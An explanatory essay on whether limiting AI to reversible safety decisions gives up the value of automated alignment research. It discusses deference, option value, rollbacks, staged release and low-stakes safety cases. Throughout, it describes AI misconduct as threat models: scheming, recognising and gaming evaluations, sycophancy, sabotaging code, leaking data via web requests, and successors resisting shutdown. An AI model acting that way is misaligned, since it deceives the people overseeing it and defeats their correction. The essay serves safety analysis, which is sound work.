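# Does limiting AI to reversible safety decisions give up most of the value of automation?

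## The proposal to let AI make only reversible decisions, and the objection to it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build new AI systems by writing training code, preparing data, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Alignment research is the part of that work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. An alignment researcher might study why a model deceives its users, or how to write a test that detects the deception.

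AI developers already automate a great deal of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the public figures. As of November 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Agents "lead" work when they complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct course and approve the outputs, so the 26% measures labour more than authority. The report finds that people still set the broad directions and make the go/no-go decisions on matters such as large training runs and deployments.

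The main reason to hand safety work to AI is lack of time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable ones. In the other, people use capable AI systems to get better at handling AI safely. He thinks that if capability work runs on fast, plentiful AI labour while safety work depends on slow, scarce human labour, people will probably run out of time. The milestone he wants is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

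### One project, from first experiment to release

Suppose a developer wants its next model to deceive users less often, and a researcher proposes a new training method. The developer tries the method on a small model, then uses it to train the next large one, which it then evaluates and releases. Someone has to make several decisions along the way.

- In the experiment: which kinds of deception to measure, which variants of the method to try, what to compare them with, and whether a good result is solid enough to build on.
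- In training: whether the method goes into the next model, whether to approve the full training run, and whether to pause or change the run when something looks odd.
- In the assessment: which tests to run, whether a bad score points to a fault in the model or in the test, and whether the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) is good enough.
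- At release: whether the developer's own staff and agents may use the model, whether customers may, what monitoring to keep, and whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

All of these are safety decisions, meaning choices that affect how safe an AI system is. An experiment can involve hundreds of small decisions, while a release depends on a few large ones.

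Mistakes can also carry over from one stage to the next. The method might teach the model to be honest only when it recognises a test, and the assessment might miss this. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently during them, and that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A developer that misreads the experiment may therefore get no further warning before release.

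### Deference by degrees

Deference means letting an AI system's judgment settle a decision without a person checking it on the merits, even if a person formally signs off. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts a decision as handed over if the person technically in the loop does, in practice, whatever the AI recommends. He compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

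Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, treats deference as a spectrum. At the cautious end, the developer assumes that the AI may be a schemer, a system that pretends to share its developer's goals while working against them, and keeps safeguards that would work even if it is. At the other end, which Greenblatt mostly discusses, the developer drops those safeguards and trusts AI systems to do virtually all the work of developing their successors, to manage outside risks and to make the strategic decisions. In between, a developer can defer fully on some tasks and not at all on others. Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

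Something like this is already happening at Anthropic, where safety reviewers never read most of what the agents do. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The 50 includes only dedicated safety reviews, and the engineer who set a task may still look at the result.

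Deference is different from handoff and trust. Handoff is the point at which AI systems take over most of the work and decisions of AI development and safety. Pistillo and colleagues use the word for the whole process leading to that point, and say that the leading companies expect to complete it between 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo separates handing over decisions from handing over trust, which happens when an AI could do the developer serious harm if it chose to. He gives the example of a programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase, knowing that it could insert security holes he would not notice. In the deception project, even if a rule reserved every decision listed above for people, they could still depend on an agent that wrote the test code.

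### The reversible-only rule

The reversible-only rule is a form of task-by-task deference in which AI may make reversible decisions and people make the irreversible ones, called reserved decisions. A decision is reversible if people can undo its important effects, with acceptable effort and expense, before those effects do lasting harm. In the deception project, an AI could choose which variant of the method to try next on the small model, since a poor choice would waste little besides some computing. A person would decide whether to publish the weights, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

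The rationale for limiting AI to reversible decisions is that people can then find and correct its errors. This matters more as the number of decisions grows. Shu and Wei (2026) show in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that if each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and a million actions, that is about 63%. At that volume, even an AI system that is almost always right will probably do something nobody can undo, unless it is prevented from taking irreversible actions.

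Shu and Wei also write the rule as a formal condition. If a decision is hard to reverse, whether for physical, strategic, legal, financial or political reasons, the AI must have no authority to carry it out without substantive outside reversal. They do not think this condition is sufficient alone, so they add two more. These bar AI systems from directly controlling critical resources, such as computing clusters and privileged credentials, and from expanding their own permissions beyond a small fixed rate without outside approval. From the three conditions they derive a theorem that people stay in control, though the proof adds little because the conditions already bound the AI's power.

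Anthropic has proposed a procedure on its Alignment Science blog that relies on the same logic. If staff saw signs of misalignment after fine-tuning (later training that adjusts an already trained model), they would look quickly for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They would roll out the model only when it appeared well aligned, and would keep monitoring it. The plan deals with failed training attempts and does not let AI decide whether to try again. But like the reversible-only rule, it would work because a failed attempt uses up time and computing but leaves the developer able to try again.

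Nobody seems to have published exactly this rule for safety decisions, and the closest versions differ from it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which proposes a framework for using AI in scientific research, would allow broad delegation of routine and reversible actions and suggests stronger authorization for those that are costly, risky or difficult to reverse. That test covers more than reversibility, since a costly action may be reversible. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "leash": the AI itself would be trained to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons, and the AI might first teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman sorts decisions by consequence rather than reversibility,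 so his leash would require approval for some decisions that the reversible-only rule would let AI make alone.

### The objection

Critics think such limits protect people from AI's mistakes by excluding AI from the places where it would help most. Their argument has four premises when applied to safety decisions.

1. Much of the value of automation lies in the consequential decisions.
2. Most consequential decisions are irreversible.
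3. If people keep the irreversible decisions, people set the pace of the whole process.
4. Rivals will not wait for a developer that moves at that pace.

The conclusion is that a developer that follows the reversible-only rule gives up most of the value of automation, and that competition will push the developer to drop the rule.

This argument is assembled from several authors. The closest to a single statement of it is an exchange under *Alignment as Translation*, an essay by the alignment researcher John S. Wentworth. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had written in his Alignment Newsletter that an "undo button" would be his preferred approach if the main danger were AI misunderstanding what people want. He did not think it was, and an AI that actively pursues its own goals might stop anyone from pressing the button. In the exchange, he guessed that making AI slow and reversible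 would eliminate about 95% of the problems that come from misunderstanding. The reply, evidently Wentworth's, was that this would not be realistic for an economically competitive AI, because too many uses need actions that are irreversible or too fast for a person to double-check. He also expected most of the value to come from solving the hard problems that remained, so solving 95% of the problems might yield less than 10% of the value, perhaps less than 1%.

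Those percentages are intuitions, based mostly on his industry experience of trying to automate things. Shah shared the intuition about where value lies but expected developers to use each safe system to build a better one, so the loss would shrink over time. Wentworth doubted that this process would converge. Both were discussing AI across the economy, and what holds for self-driving cars or trading software may not hold for choosing a deception experiment.

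In AI development, Kokotajlo's view comes closest to the claim that the value lies in the consequential decisions. He expects, though he says he is not confident, that companies will trust AI systems too early but hand over decisions too late. People would stay in the loop long after they mostly slow things down, when AI systems could have solved many problems better and faster. In Carlsmith's picture, by contrast, if building advanced AI safely takes a huge amount of work, much of the value lies in the quantity of competent research, and less in the few large decisions at the end.

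The claim that consequential decisions are mostly irreversible has the least support. Pistillo and colleagues, the most obvious source for it, list approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents as decisions people should be accountable for. But they define the group as decisions whose effects, if the decision were wrong, would be severe *or* hard to reverse. A decision whose effects could be severe but could be undone in time would fit that definition, and the reversible-only rule would still let AI make it.

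Pistillo and colleagues argue that a research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage, so each stage that people keep holds the process back more as the other stages speed up. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This suggests that human involvement slows research, but one person can keep many sessions open, so an idle session does not necessarily mean a delayed project. Carlsmith argues that supervision need not cause delay, because automated research could in principle go ahead while people evaluate it and intervene only when they find a problem.

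*Automation collapse* argues that if developers validate automated alignment research by empirical testing, people will still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for methods that people wrote. If that is right, people will have to do the assessment in the deception project whether or not the developer adopts the reversible-only rule, so the rule does not cause the delay.

Many authors accept the premise about rivals, including some who favour limits. Greenblatt says it is increasingly uncompetitive not to defer to AI. Shu and Wei expect efficiency pressure to weaken their own boundaries, and Schulman concedes that there would be a lot of pressure to get rid of his leash because it slows things down. Pistillo and colleagues add that the companies themselves expect an early lead in time over the nearest rival to grow into a lasting one.

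Even if the first two premises are true, they don't establish that the rule gives up most of the value of automation. If consequential decisions carry 60% of that value, and irreversible ones account for 70% of this share, the rule directly withholds 42%, which is a lot but less than half. To show a loss of more than half, the critic needs the claim about pace, that waiting for people also lowers the value of everything AI is allowed to decide. The premise about rivals is a prediction that developers will refuse to accept the loss, and doesn't affect its size.

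### Two meanings of "most of the value"

"Most of the value" can mean most of the speedup, which is how many times faster the whole process runs with AI than without it. It can also mean most of the benefit, which is how good the outcome is, including how safe the released model is. The critics tend to switch between these meanings, and Kokotajlo's "better and faster" includes both.

In the deception project, a developer could lose most of the speedup from automation and still get much of the benefit, or the reverse. If AI agents test two hundred variants of the training method in the time a human team would need for five, but staff then take their usual two months to approve training and release, the project finishes only slightly sooner. The method may still be far better, though, which would give the public a more honest model. If staff instead approve everything within a day but choose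 the wrong method where the AI would have chosen the right one, the developer keeps nearly all the speedup and loses much of the benefit.

The two-month delay can even help, if during it someone notices that the model behaves honestly only in tests. Handing AI the large decisions also may not make things faster. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress might well slow down within a couple of weeks of a handoff, because AI systems that shared human values would be alarmed at how fast progress was going and might negotiate a slowdown better than people had. On that view, the gain from deferring to AI on consequential decisions is better judgment, and the speedup may shrink.

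Competition mainly affects speedup, because a rival can see when a developer releases its model much more easily than it can see how honest that model is.

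## Which decisions in AI development can be undone

The critics' claim that most consequential decisions are irreversible depends on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible because time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. In that sense even a small failed experiment is irreversible, and the reversible-only rule would leave AI nothing to decide. A careless defender of the rule can make the opposite mistake and call any decision reversible as long as the developer has a backup.

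### Three questions about undoing a decision

Whether people can undo a decision depends on the answers to three questions:

- What can they restore?
- What does restoring it cost?
- How long do they have?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small company, examines what people can restore after an AI agent edits a file, changes a database or sends a message. Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the full earlier state, whoever wants to restore it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

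The condition about outsiders matters most in AI development. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at a given point in training, so they can usually return to an earlier version. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the model did, or what people did with it, in the meantime.

Reversibility "converts an error into a cost", according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out rules for automating software security. This only helps if the developer can bear the cost. A developer that deletes its best model could in principle train another, but few people would call the deletion reversible if the replacement took six months and most of a year's budget.

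An undo that works a minute after an edit can do damage a day later if others have made changes since, and this time limit is easy to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer make legitimate changes, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping ones. Similarly, withdrawing a model after customers have built products on it breaks those products.

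Reversibility comes in degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats it as the extent to which an action's effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, or would go away if people tried to reverse them. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of clearing an old forest for farmland. A new forest may later grow there and look much the same, but its ecology will be different.

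The share of decisions that count as irreversible depends a lot on where people draw the line. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that AI agents can use, of which 203 do more than read information. They put 115 of the 203, or 57%, in their strictest class, which includes any intended disclosure to outsiders. Sufi then used AI assistance to rate a sample of the tools. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Since one small team couldn't apply its own scale consistently to file edits and database calls, a claim that "most" decisions in AI development are irreversible needs evidence beyond intuition.

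### One-way and two-way doors

Amazon drew a simpler version of this distinction for management decisions in its letter to shareholders for 2015. It called decisions that are both consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, "one-way doors", and said people should make them slowly and after wide consultation. It called most decisions "two-way doors", which can be reversed, and said individuals or small groups with good judgment should make them quickly. Amazon complained that large organisations apply the slow process to both kinds, which makes them slow, afraid of risk and too reluctant to experiment.

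The reversible-only rule gives AI the role that Amazon gives to the quick decision-maker. Amazon's view that most decisions are reversible, or "two-way doors," doesn't refute the critics, because Amazon was counting all decisions and the critics are counting consequential ones. But a decision can be both consequential and reversible. Examples may include a large training run and a release that the developer can withdraw.

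Amazon suggests in a footnote to the letter that companies that make the opposite mistake, habitually using the quick process for one-way decisions, go out of business before they get large. This is less reassuring for AI than for retail, because a shop that makes a terrible irreversible decision mostly harms itself. Much of the harm from a bad AI release may fall on people who had no say in it, and the developer may survive to make the same mistake again.

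### Why irreversible decisions call for more caution

The economic argument for treating irreversible decisions differently goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). It showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the expected net benefit of an activity, in which case an efficient policy would restrict it somewhat. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner learns what the land will be worth in the second period only when that period starts.

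An owner who preserves the land now can wait for the information and then pick the better use. An owner who has to settle both periods now can only pick the use that looks better on average. If A is the later value of preserving the land and B the later value of developing it, the difference between the two positions is:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E means the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The option value is never negative, because an owner who waits can always make the choice they would have made in advance. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so an owner who cares only about the average result should still be willing to pay to decide later.

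The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose that a release gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. If the release is permanent, it is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

and the developer shouldn't go ahead. If the developer can withdraw the model once the harm shows, so that the bad case costs 5 instead of 100, the release is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7.

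With the same model and the same odds, a release that the developer should otherwise refuse becomes worth making if the developer can withdraw it.

The value of +7 is correct only if people always notice the harm in time. If they notice it with probability q, the release is worth −12 + 19q, which is positive only when q is above about 63%. A developer that can withdraw a model but notices only half of the serious problems in time should still refuse this release.

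Waiting is worth something only if people learn from it, and it can do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where spending on controls may be irreversible but so is the warming that happens while governments wait. The option value is also not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, it mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. For an AI release, the probability and size of the harm may likewise matter more than whether the developer can withdraw the model.

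Fisher's land example also shows that one answer to a question can be reversible when the other is not. An owner who preserves land can still develop it later, but can't undo the development. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but can't withdraw them once they are public. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) classifies a robot manufacturer's decision to halt work on safety controls as reversible in a worked example. The reversible-only rule could therefore let AI block a release while people keep the power to approve one. That would give AI some authority over even the largest decisions, although a long series of refusals could do lasting damage, for example by delaying an urgent fix.

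### Eight decisions compared

The table applies the three questions to eight decisions that AI developers make. The entries are for a developer that keeps ordinary backups and has not yet taken special precautions.

| Decision | What people can restore | What they can't restore | How long they have | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | The model, data and code as they were | Some computing and staff time | Until other work builds on the result | Yes |
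| Fine-tuning | The model before fine-tuning | Computing time, and some of the value of the tests | As long as the saved copy exists | Yes |
| Large training run | Any saved checkpoint | Months of time, a great deal of money | As long as the checkpoints exist and the model stays contained | In its effects, but not its cost |
| Internal deployment with tools | Access rights, and files with backups | Messages already sent, exposed secrets, actions outside the company | From minutes to months, depending on the tools | Partly |
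| Release through an API | The previous model, for every user at once | What users did or learned in the meantime | Until the harm becomes lasting | Mostly, if harm is slow |
| Open-weight release | The developer's own download page | Every copy that others hold | Until the first download | No |
| Publication of a method | The official text, through a correction or retraction | Readers' knowledge | Until someone reads it | No |
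| Deletion of weights | At most a similar model, through retraining | The exact model, and the chance to study it | Until the last copy is gone | No, but a backup avoids the problem |

### Experiments and training

In the deception project, a mistake in a small experiment is easy to undo unless people believe the wrong result and build on it, because they then have to find everything that depended on it. But most single experiments are in what alignment researchers call a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do serious harm.

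Fine-tuning can also be undone because it leaves the earlier model intact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, involved new post-training, which is further training after the first and broadest stage. If an update turns out badly, the developer can discard it and return to the earlier model. Anthropic's plan to rewind a suspicious fine-tuning run works for the same reason.

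Developers can easily overlook that retrying a training run weakens the evidence from safety tests, as well as using more computing power. Suppose that a training method never makes the model honest, and that a test wrongly passes a deceptive model 10% of the time. If the developer tries up to ten times and keeps the first version that passes, the chance of accepting a deceptive model is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, assuming that the test's errors are independent. Restoring the model after each failure doesn't make a later pass as informative as a pass on the first attempt.

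A large training run costs far more, but checkpoints limit the loss. If a fault enters in week four and people notice it in week nine, they can go back to the checkpoint from week four and lose five weeks of work instead of nine. The loss depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed, so better monitoring makes the run more reversible. A developer that notices the fault only at the end, or discovers that the original design was wrong, may have to start over.

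Whether a wasted training run counts as reversible depends on whether the developer can bear the loss. The run may be a disaster for the company without harming anyone outside it. The developer could guard against that with a spending limit, which would let AI approve cheap runs and leave expensive ones to people. The reason for involving people would then be cost, which is different from the reason the critics give.

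Training can also have effects outside the company that restoring a checkpoint can't undo, for example if the model can use the internet during the run or if someone steals its weights.

Training a more capable successor is the hardest case, and people disagree about whether a developer could undo it. On one view it is like any other training run, since the developer still has the old model and can shut down the new one. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that if the first AI systems people defer to are aligned and wise enough, they may improve these qualities in each later generation, so early flaws need not last. He is fairly confident that something like this "basin of good deference" exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. The opposing view is that a successor might mislead or resist the people deciding whether to shut it down. Greenblatt also accepts that people can't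 control sufficiently capable AI systems that work against them, and he warns that handing over badly could lead directly to catastrophe instead of only costing more time. On both views, undoing the step depends on whether anyone who notices a problem still has the power to act. Training a successor is therefore reversible while the developer can contain it and may not be afterwards, but nobody knows exactly where that limit lies.

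### Use inside the company

Internal deployment means making a model available only to a company's own staff, and perhaps a few outside experts. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that recent models appear to have been used this way before their public release. A company can withdraw access in minutes, but undoing the model's work may take longer. If an agent has written code for three months and people then find signs that it was sabotaging them, they have to check everything it wrote and everything built on top of it. At a company like Anthropic, where AI agents write most of the new code, there may be no clean earlier version worth going back to.

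Whether a model's effects can be undone depends more on the tools it can use than on the number of people who can use it. A model that can only answer questions leaves little to undo, but an agent that can send email, change permissions or spend money can do things that restoring a backup would not undo.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what the agent did before it. An agent that has read confidential files can leak them by requesting a web page, because the page's address can contain the data. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that treats any action capable of sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on records of earlier agent runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In each of 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, the guard would have stopped at the harmful action to ask for approval.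 A simpler rule that asks before any action that changes something would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating web page requests as possible leaks.

Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so tracking what the agent had read added almost no interruptions. But either rule would have interrupted people about 1.6 times per run, which is a lot for a company running thousands of agents.

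### Release through an API

An API lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can do after release, including monitoring use, limiting it, revoking a customer's access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. So the developer can restore its service to its previous state at any time, but it can't undo the effects the service has already had on customers.

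OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a well-documented example of a decision that was undone. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff knew something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

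OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it still had the old version and all of ChatGPT's users got the model from OpenAI. It fully restored the old model with modest effort, within about five days of the first rollout. The rollback couldn't undo the conversations users had already had. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas, and the rollback came too late for anyone who had already acted on such responses.

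The example suggests that a developer can undo an API release if it can notice the harm and withdraw the model before the harm becomes lasting. For GPT-4o, noticing the harm took about three days and withdrawing the model took one. That would mostly be fast enough for a harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional reliance on the model, but not for one that a single conversation can cause, such as instructions for a weapon.

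A developer can sometimes take a model down and restore it later. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users in June 2026, after a US government order restricted access by foreign nationals and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the government lifted the order on June 30, with a new filter that the company says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Users went almost three weeks without the model, and the new filter also blocks more legitimate coding work than before.

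### Releases and deletions that nobody can take back

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't recall the copies. It also can't make users install a corrected version, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, or see how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that one person can remove a model's safety features and share the altered version with many others.

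That makes open-weight release the clearest case for the critics, but an irreversible decision is not always consequential. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 and found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Other leading open-weight models performed comparably. If people can already download a similar model, releasing another adds less harm, even though the release can't be undone. The first open-weight model to cross some dangerous threshold would add more, and a developer may not know whether its model is the first.

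Publishing a research method is also permanent, because a correction can't make readers forget what they learned. For safety research this is often good. Greenblatt, for example, suggests that publishing alignment methods could reduce the danger from other developers' AI systems. A paper on how to catch deceptive models is riskier, since it might help someone, or a later model trained on the paper, avoid being caught. Most methods carry little risk, so requiring a person to fully review every publication would take more time than it was worth.

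Deleting weights differs from the other two because the developer can easily make it reversible by keeping a copy, so that deletion only takes the model out of use. Without a copy, retraining will at best produce a similar model, and researchers lose the chance to investigate what the old one did. Someone might steal the copy, but a developer that worries about this can delete it later.

### Making decisions more reversible by taking them in stages

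A developer can also change the answers to the three questions by taking a decision in stages, for example by giving a model to a small group first. Anthropic has done a version of this with Mythos 5. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, describes Fable 5 as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5, which the company makes available only to selected users. If those users run into a serious problem, far fewer people will have encountered it, and the developer can withdraw the model more easily.

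This takes time, and more AI labour does little to reduce the delay, because the developer is waiting for evidence from real use. Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 conversations a day would need about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and would produce about three cases on average in that time. A full release with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases every day, so people would probably notice sooner. But if noticing and withdrawing the model took four days, about 400 users would get the bad advice first.

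Another way to make a decision reversible is to delay its effect. An AI could schedule the deletion of an old model's weights for 30 days later, and a person could cancel it before then. This requires only some extra storage, but the same delay on a release would cost a month of sales. A delay also does no good unless someone reviews the decision in that time, which is doubtful at a company that already has more flagged transcripts than its staff can read.

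A developer can also break one large decision into several smaller ones. In the example of the robot manufacturer, the company first decides whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence. It can reverse that choice, and it knows more by the time it decides whether to deploy. However, somebody still has to make the deployment decision, and splitting it into stages tends to make a release harder to refuse, because by then the company may have put in a year of work and passed five reviews.

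Staged deployment fails when the early stages don't reveal the problem. Before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results looked good because the users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have missed the problem too. A model that recognises tests could cause a worse failure by behaving well until the last stage. Internal deployment is also an odd first stage because, although it involves few users, it may give the model more access to the developer's systems than any later stage.

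Open-weight release limits staging most, because every precaution has to work before the last step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers decide how open to make each model based on demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This can keep a dangerous model from going out, but it can't call one back. Suppose that the release in the earlier example is an open-weight release, and that the developer first runs a limited trial. The delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9, and a harm that the trial reveals costs 5. If the trial reveals the harm half the time, the plan is worth

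0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100) = −3.3.

The plan has no value unless the trial catches about two-thirds of the harmful cases. With an API release, the developer would have another chance to catch whatever the trial missed.

### How far the premise holds

Most training decisions can be undone, contrary to critics' claim that consequential decisions are mostly irreversible. Developers can go back to an earlier model, though they lose time and money. The exception is the decision to train a successor so capable that people might not be able to contain it, which may well be irreversible.

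Deployment is only partly reversible. A developer can always withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whether people use it inside the company or through an API, but it can't undo what the model has already done. How much this matters depends on the model's tools and on how quickly a mistake does lasting harm. Releasing weights and publishing methods can't be undone. But these decisions are separate from offering a model through an API, and a company can avoid the most dangerous of them by never releasing its weights.

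The critics can fairly reply that kinds of decisions shouldn't just be counted, because one bad open-weight release may do more harm than a thousand bad fine-tuning runs. They can also point out that whether a decision can be undone depends on how capable the model is. GPT-4o's flattery took days to do most of its damage, which gave OpenAI time to act. A model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers might do permanent harm in an afternoon. A rollback would work as well as it did in 2025, but it would come too late, so people may need to decide on API releases a few models from now, although AI could safely decide on them today.

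## How much research work is reversible

Defenders of the reversible-only rule can accept that publishing a model's weights is permanent and still argue that the rule gives up little of the value of automation. Alignment researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments, writing and fixing code, and working out what the results mean, and a mistake in any of these usually wastes only time and computing. If AI can do this work without causing lasting harm, people can make the few irreversible decisions themselves and still automate most of the research.

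The defenders have a well-developed theory of why people can correct errors in research, but much less evidence about how much of the work is reversible. That share depends heavily on whether one counts decisions, hours or consequences.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where no small number of decisions can do serious harm. People therefore care only about an AI system's average behavior over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people.

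The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. The latency, k, is how many decisions it makes before people can train it on the results of an earlier one. The stakes, ρ (the Greek letter rho), are the most that any single decision can change the final outcome. The goal is for the system to do worse than a perfectly aligned one by no more than about

ρ × k × √T

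in total, give or take a constant factor. This total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Suppose that the worst possible decision wastes one hour of work, that people retrain the system after every 100 decisions, and that the constant is one. After a million decisions the limit is 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 hours, which is 10% of the million hours the system could have wasted. After 100 million decisions it is 1%. But if a single decision could cost a billion hours, the limit would be so high that it would guarantee nothing.

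Christiano measures the loss from a decision by assuming that every later decision is good. If later decisions can repair a mistake, the only loss is the repair work and the delay. ρ therefore roughly measures the damage people can't undo, so defenders of the reversible-only rule can use his argument. Low stakes and reversibility still differ, since sending a trivial email is irreversible but low-stakes.

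With continued retraining, people don't have to predict every situation in which the AI might go wrong. An agent that has only run experiments on small models might misread results from a larger one. In a low-stakes setting, the researchers can accept a few lost experiments and add the corrected cases to the training data. If the agent's mistakes could do permanent damage, they would have to find the weakness before using the agent.

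Retraining improves only later decisions, so someone still has to repair the damage from earlier ones. It also requires a training signal that distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect signal, which nobody has for research. Even with a perfect signal, the mathematical guarantee covers only learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though he expects something similar to hold in practice. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of low-stakes changes if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

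### A safety case for automated research

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI that does research inside an AI company. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They consider tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, such as finding a good rule for what an agent should keep in memory while it uses a computer. They leave out questions that depend on value judgements.

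The developer would run two copies of the system. One copy, the oracle, would discuss ideas with staff but couldn't run code, and staff would log and monitor the conversations. The other would work in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff would send it a question and let it use the machines freely for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, to do what would take a human one or two weeks. It would return something like a research paper, and staff would then reset the data centre.

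The developer would train the system through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a person (or a model trained to imitate one) picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. If the rules work, honesty is the best strategy. The developer would keep training this way while the agent worked, and would use the agent's paper only if it survived repeated debates.

The safety case rests on four claims:

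1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use.
4. A system that makes errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues defend the last claim, that the setting is low-stakes, by counting bad actions. Suppose that an agent needs at least Z bad actions to sabotage a piece of research without anyone noticing, for example by faking data, running misleading experiments and hiding bugs. If a fraction ε of its n actions in a run are bad, it takes about εn bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes each of these as harmful as it can. The run is safe only if Z is well above εn.

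With 1,000 actions in a run and an error rate of 0.5%, the agent takes about five bad actions. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 20 in one run is about 3 in 10 million. If sabotage takes only three, the chance is about 88%. The argument therefore depends on how many bad actions sabotage takes. The developer would have to estimate that by working through the ways an agent might do it.

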